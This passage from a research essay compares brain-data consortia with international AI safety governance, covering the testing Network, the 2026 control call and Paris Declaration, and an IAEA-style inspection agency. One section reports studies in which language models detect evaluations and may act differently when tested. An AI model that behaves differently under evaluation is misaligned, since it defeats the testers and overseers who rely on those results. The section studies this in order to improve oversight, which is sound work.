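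The final step is the weakest, because coordination may not require a new body. The OECD already works on the subject. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that two OECD policy groups, one made up largely of privacy officials and the other of neurotechnology experts, wrote a paper on governing brain data. But China is not an OECD member, and a new body could include it.

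A new body would also need regulators to take part and accept its advice. It could publish model contracts, explain national rules and help archives recognise one another's safeguards, but it could not make the American government lift a ban on sharing data with China. The argument is therefore convincing for a modest advisory service, but much less so for a body meant to overcome security restrictions.

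### Where the Network fits

The Network is a coordinating forum. Each AI safety institute spends its own government's money, and Britain, as coordinator, cannot give the others orders. The joint testing exercises were a little like a temporary federation, because participants followed common protocols, but the United States could skip the third exercise and remain a member.

The Network's coordinating role is arguably now nominal. It has apparently published no joint exercise since July 2025, and governments and companies agree on access to unreleased models without it. But the American institute hosted the December 2025 meeting, and in 2026 the members published their areas of consensus and then their first best practice document.

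Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of commitment, particularly for a country that wants others to adopt its methods. The two documents are stronger evidence, because members had to agree on detailed advice about prompts, samples and grading. The Network therefore helps develop methods for testing models, but it has very little role in deciding who may test a model or what should happen if the model fails.

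### The September 2026 call for control

Several governments want to go beyond shared methods. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers published a joint call during the UN General Assembly. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks.
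- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

The Finnish list had 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, had 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Five of the Network's ten members were on the Finnish list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

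The third request is the most ambitious, but its wording is the weakest. Signatories promised only to explore the idea of an institution and did not specify its budget, voting rules or powers. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions.

### The Paris Declaration

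On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting where governments, companies and researchers agreed on a more detailed text. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full version, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), combines firm commitments with looser ones.

| Subject | Firmer commitments | Looser wording |
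|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | the repository "could" include testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results |
| Responsibility | comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build in ways to shut models down | developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; governments recognise the need to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
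| Warnings | share information and set up reporting and early warning; governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | signatories see value in common categories of incident and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The shutdown commitment also covers training and internal use, when the public has no access to a model. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They also commit to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight.

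Published accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on the states because it comes from a signatory government. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

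The declaration recognises the role that the Network "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible. The standard format for findings could be especially useful because the Network's members could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. But the text sets no deadline, budget or penalty, and names no one to run the repository. Without a funder, the repository could face the same problem as Neurodata Without Borders. A safety group told The Next Web that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

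### An agency with inspectors

The September call's language about verification resembles older proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield (2024) gives a detailed proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, write safeguards, and check that countries' own regulations met them.

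It could grow out of the Network in stages. Institutes would first test leading models and strengthen the Network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at summits and begin to monitor compliance. Finally, they would try out audits and inspections of data centres. The first two stages have begun.

A separate agreement would give countries a reason to accept inspection by allowing only those that met the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few exporting countries could therefore enforce the agreement, at least until others learned to make equivalent chips.

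The proposal assumes that AI progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if algorithms improve significantly or developers can spread training across many places. An inspector who counts chips could then miss a dangerous model that needed fewer chips.

Testing the models themselves raises another problem, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Full access to the weights does not solve this. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if the overseer can judge what it oversees. Rost compared six forms of oversight, including the IAEA model and the British institute, but the ratings are one person's judgement, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

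This objection applies more to evaluating models than to auditing data centres, since an inspector can count chips without understanding the model they are training. An agency could probably check the size of a training run more reliably than it could certify that the resulting model is safe.

Countries would also have less freedom to refuse such an agency than they have with the Network. A country could stay out, but it would lose access to chips, and a member could not turn inspectors away whenever it liked. The United States would have to agree, because American companies design many of the chips. Its absence from the September and November texts suggests that it is not ready to do so.

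### Smaller deals

Two governments can often agree faster than ten. If each has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, as before, both would accept it 81% of the time. But ten members would need 45 separate deals to connect every pair, and their terms would probably differ.

Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, share more information, and regularly discuss AI capabilities, new risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two countries can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

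The Network's other members, such as Kenya and Singapore, have no access to that channel. The deal could still help them if Britain and Canada bring jointly tested methods to the Network. It could also make the Network less important if the two countries discuss their most useful findings only with close allies.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue that July, described the two countries as moving further apart. Britain may try to bring more governments together in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc reported.

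### What brain research predicts for each form

The following predictions are inferences from a few brain research projects. None of these projects or proposals makes them about AI.

A central project, such as a jointly funded AI testing centre, would probably build shared tools faster than the Network, but face a public dispute over its priorities within five years. A common budget lets leaders hire engineers and plan ahead, but it also gives groups that lose money a reason to fight the leadership. This prediction would be wrong if no dispute forced the centre to change its leaders or programme, or if the centre built no more shared tools than the Network. The evidence for a dispute comes mainly from the Human Brain Project, where Markram's unusually ambitious aims also contributed to the conflict. A centre that gave members a real say from the start might avoid such a dispute.

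**Federation.** Institutes would probably need about five years to form a federation with fees and binding service agreements, because each member has to obtain authority and money at home before it can sign. After that, shared tools should survive the departure of one member better than they do now, because the others would have a duty to maintain them and a legal body to collect the fees. The first prediction would be wrong if most of the Network's members signed such agreements within two years of starting, and the second would be wrong if shared tools fell out of date within two years of a large payer leaving. EBRAINS supports the first prediction, but it has not yet had to survive without EU money.

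**Coordinating forum.** Unless it gains money or powers, the Network will probably keep publishing guidance and running voluntary exercises, but will not make members open their models or secret tests to one another, because members can stay out of proposals they dislike. This prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, a decision by the Network had led a member to grant access it had previously refused, or if the Network had stopped producing joint guidance.

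Brain consortia offer no basis for a comparable prediction about an AI agency with inspectors, because none has had the power to inspect a country against its will.

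## How far brain research is a guide to AI safety

The predictions about AI safety institutes depend on an argument from comparison, which has four premises:

1. In both fields, members need data or tests that none of them can produce alone.
2. Each member keeps legal control over what it contributes.
3. Whoever shares bears most of the cost and risk, while most of the benefit goes to others.
4. Similar incentives produce similar outcomes.

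If all four hold, AI safety institutes should find the same things easy and hard to share as brain researchers have.

No published work appears to compare brain data consortia with shared AI safety infrastructure, so nobody else has tested the comparison made here. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) connects neuroscience to AI safety, but through scientific methods, such as using brain data to fine-tune AI systems. *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* treats neuroscience as a "stress test" for shared research infrastructure and calls for long-term, renewable support from funders. It is about science in general, not governments that test AI.

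### Do the premises hold?

Brain researchers in a small country clearly need partners, because they cannot find enough patients with a rare disease at home. In AI, the need varies by Network member. Britain or the United States can write a test in English and run it on an open model without help. They still need native speakers to test other languages, and a second institute to show whether a result depends on their own methods. The members with the most staff therefore need the Network least, which makes deals between two of them more attractive.

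Members keep legal control over their tests, staff and findings, but they don't own the leading models, so they control only part of what they might want to share.

The premise that contributors bear the burden while others benefit holds for secret test questions and for upkeep. It fails for methods, because a member gains influence when others adopt its way of testing. Brain research has a similar exception, since laboratories converted their files to the BIDS format for their own benefit. This supports the prediction that methods will spread first.

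The comparison is weakest where it infers similar outcomes from similar incentives. NWB and EBRAINS both depended on funders who prefer to build new things, yet NWB lost its main grant and EBRAINS received a smaller one. Governments may also fund AI testing more reliably than brain archives because they see testing as a matter of national security. Incentives can show what pressures institutes will face, but other conditions also affect what they do.

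### Models can recognise a test

A published AI test can become unreliable if its questions enter a model's training data, a problem that brain scans don't have. Even when the questions are new, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Ten institutes could use the same prompts, settings and graders, get the same score, and all be wrong about how the model behaves with real users. Volunteers in brain studies also know that scientists are watching them, but this hardly affects a scan of the brain's structure.

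In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of AI use into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. A 2025 study of nine models found scores of up to 0.83, but it used a different set of records.

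Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represented test prompts and real-use prompts differently internally, even though nobody had asked the models to tell the two apart.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

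This objection mainly means that agreement between institutes' scores will be weaker evidence that a model is safe. Institutes will probably still adopt common software before they get comparable scores. The objection weakens the prediction that members will share methods widely, because they may hide a test's details to keep it realistic, but it strengthens the prediction that they will keep current test questions secret.

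It also makes inequality between members more likely to last. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. Only institutes with access to a model's internals can use this remedy. The predictions about consent and paying for software are unaffected.

Some measurement problems do carry over from biology. In the sorting test, about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records came from which AI model had written the answers, and this could change the ranking of the models being tested. Li and colleagues reduced the bias with a technique similar to one geneticists use to remove differences between batches of measurements.

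### Companies own the models

A hospital in ENIGMA holds the scans it analyses, but no institute in the Network owns the leading private models. Even if ten governments trusted one another completely, they could not share those models without the developers' permission or a new law.

Companies could also cooperate without the institutes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several ways, including sharing reports of safety incidents, pooling computing power, and jointly building models for safety tests. If they did all this, the closest equivalent of a brain consortium would be a group of companies.

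Company ownership strengthens the prediction that the Network will not give all its members access to models. It weakens predictions about how long that restriction will last, because a single law could give institutes access that years of negotiation had not. It has little effect on predictions about volunteers' consent or about open models, such as the one about provenance standards.

### Some findings are dangerous

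A leaked brain scan mostly harms the person or group it came from, while a published attack on common encryption could harm millions of people who had no part in the research. Hendriks and colleagues describe growing concern about the misuse of brain data and threats to mental privacy, so brain researchers face some of the same problem. But they can ask volunteers to accept the risk of publication, which is impossible to do with everyone who uses encryption.

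This supports the prediction that institutes will keep dangerous questions and findings within a small group, but it weakens the prediction that they will share methods and summaries widely, since attackers can also learn from a detailed method. It mostly doesn't affect who pays for shared software or who translates the prompts.

### AI changes within months

The brain consortia took years to produce dependable standards and sign agreements, while an AI test set can stop being useful in little more than a year. Institutes that worked at the consortia's pace might finish a standard for a kind of system that developers no longer build.

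Timescales from brain research are therefore unreliable, especially the predicted five years to form a federation. Rapid change strengthens the predictions that a shared tool will fall behind soon after its funding stops and that provenance records will outlast particular kinds of features. It doesn't affect the prediction about consent, because missing permission is a problem however fast the field moves.

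Incentives can change quickly too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to discuss placing dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The United States presented such a plan to the United Nations, but it failed as the Cold War began. A serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity. No brain consortium has faced a comparable crisis, so brain research is a poor guide to what governments would do in one.

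### Few cases and no comparison group

Several predictions depend on one or two cases. For example, the Human Brain Project is the main evidence that a central project will face a public dispute. Suppose every such project had the same chance of a dispute. The 95% confidence interval for that chance always reaches 100% if every project studied has had one, but its lower limit depends on the number of projects:

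```
1 dispute in 1 project:      0.025        = 2.5%
5 disputes in 5 projects:    0.025^(1/5)  = 48%
```

A dispute in one central project doesn't show whether such disputes are rare or certain. Even if five out of five projects had disputes, about half of all central projects could still avoid them.

The brain consortia also share funders and are connected through INCF, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated projects would. The choice of cases may be biased, because projects with public quarrels leave more records than projects that run smoothly.

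No one knows how much data neuroscientists would have shared without the consortia. Hatz reports that scholars of nuclear history have the same difficulty, because they cannot rerun history.

This objection most weakens the predictions about central projects, federations and tools with one main funder. The prediction that common software will arrive before comparable results has more support, from experiments in brain research and three joint exercises in AI. The prediction about unequal roles also draws on the Network's own records.

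### Genomics: users who help to pay

GA4GH, the genomics alliance that BRIDGE takes as its model, began in 2013. Rehm, Page and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH*, describe its 24 "driver projects", existing genomics programmes that help develop and test its standards. Each was expected to provide the equivalent of at least two full-time staff, for a total of at least 48, about twice GA4GH's own staff of 23 in 2025.

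GA4GH (2026) reports a yearly budget of about $3.4 million. Its dollar figures for 2025 imply that Britain provided 37% of the funding, Canada 31% and the United States 27%, although its text gives roughly equal shares. Either way, no country provided more than half.

Health services have also begun to depend on the standards. Genomics England, a company owned by the British government, is building a clinical platform on them with the National Health Service. According to GA4GH, Genomics England became one of its core funders in April 2026, under an agreement that runs until March 2030. Each core funder commits more than $200,000 a year. GA4GH also says that Canadian research funders now require compliance with the standards.

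Genomics therefore suggests that organisations will help to pay for a shared tool once their daily work depends on it, whereas brain research suggests that the tool will fall behind when its main funder leaves. If Britain stopped funding Inspect after regulators and auditors had built it into compulsory tests, they would have a strong reason to keep it working.

The evidence for this is still limited. A contribution of $200,000 is about 6% of GA4GH's budget, and GA4GH has not yet lost a main funder. In an appeal sent with its first annual report, GA4GH warned that the model of relying on a few core funders "is crumbling". By 2026 it had a new five-year Canadian grant, but its American and British funding remained uncertain. Genomics will be the better guide if AI testing becomes a routine legal requirement, but brain research will be better if testing remains mostly a research activity.

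### Nuclear safeguards: access in return for a benefit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the standard terms. The country accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agency must protect industrial secrets and, with narrow exceptions, may not publish what its inspectors learn. A country can also have inspectors examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing them over.

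The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 on-site checks. According to Rost, states accept these checks in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

Brain research suggests that sensitive access to AI models will stay within one country or among close allies. Nuclear safeguards suggest that access could extend much further, even to rivals, if governments received something valuable in return and inspectors kept what they saw confidential. Supporters of an AI agency modeled on the nuclear system propose advanced chips as the reward. Belfield notes that the nuclear system also began small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

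AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Rules from the 1960s could exempt a country with no more than one kilogram of plutonium, because inspectors can weigh plutonium. Dangerous abilities have no similar unit of measurement. Rost adds that judging what an AI system can do may require an evaluator of similar ability.

Chips are closer to nuclear material, because inspectors can count them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that no single precedent fits AI perfectly.

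Compulsory membership fees raise far more money than voluntary grants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) budgeted about €172 million for safeguards in 2026, according to its *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*. That is more than 50 times GA4GH's entire budget. But governments can still pay late. The EU complained that IAEA members had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total.

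A binding agreement does not guarantee access either. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. An AI agency could likewise have clear legal rights and still be unable to inspect the country that worried its members most.
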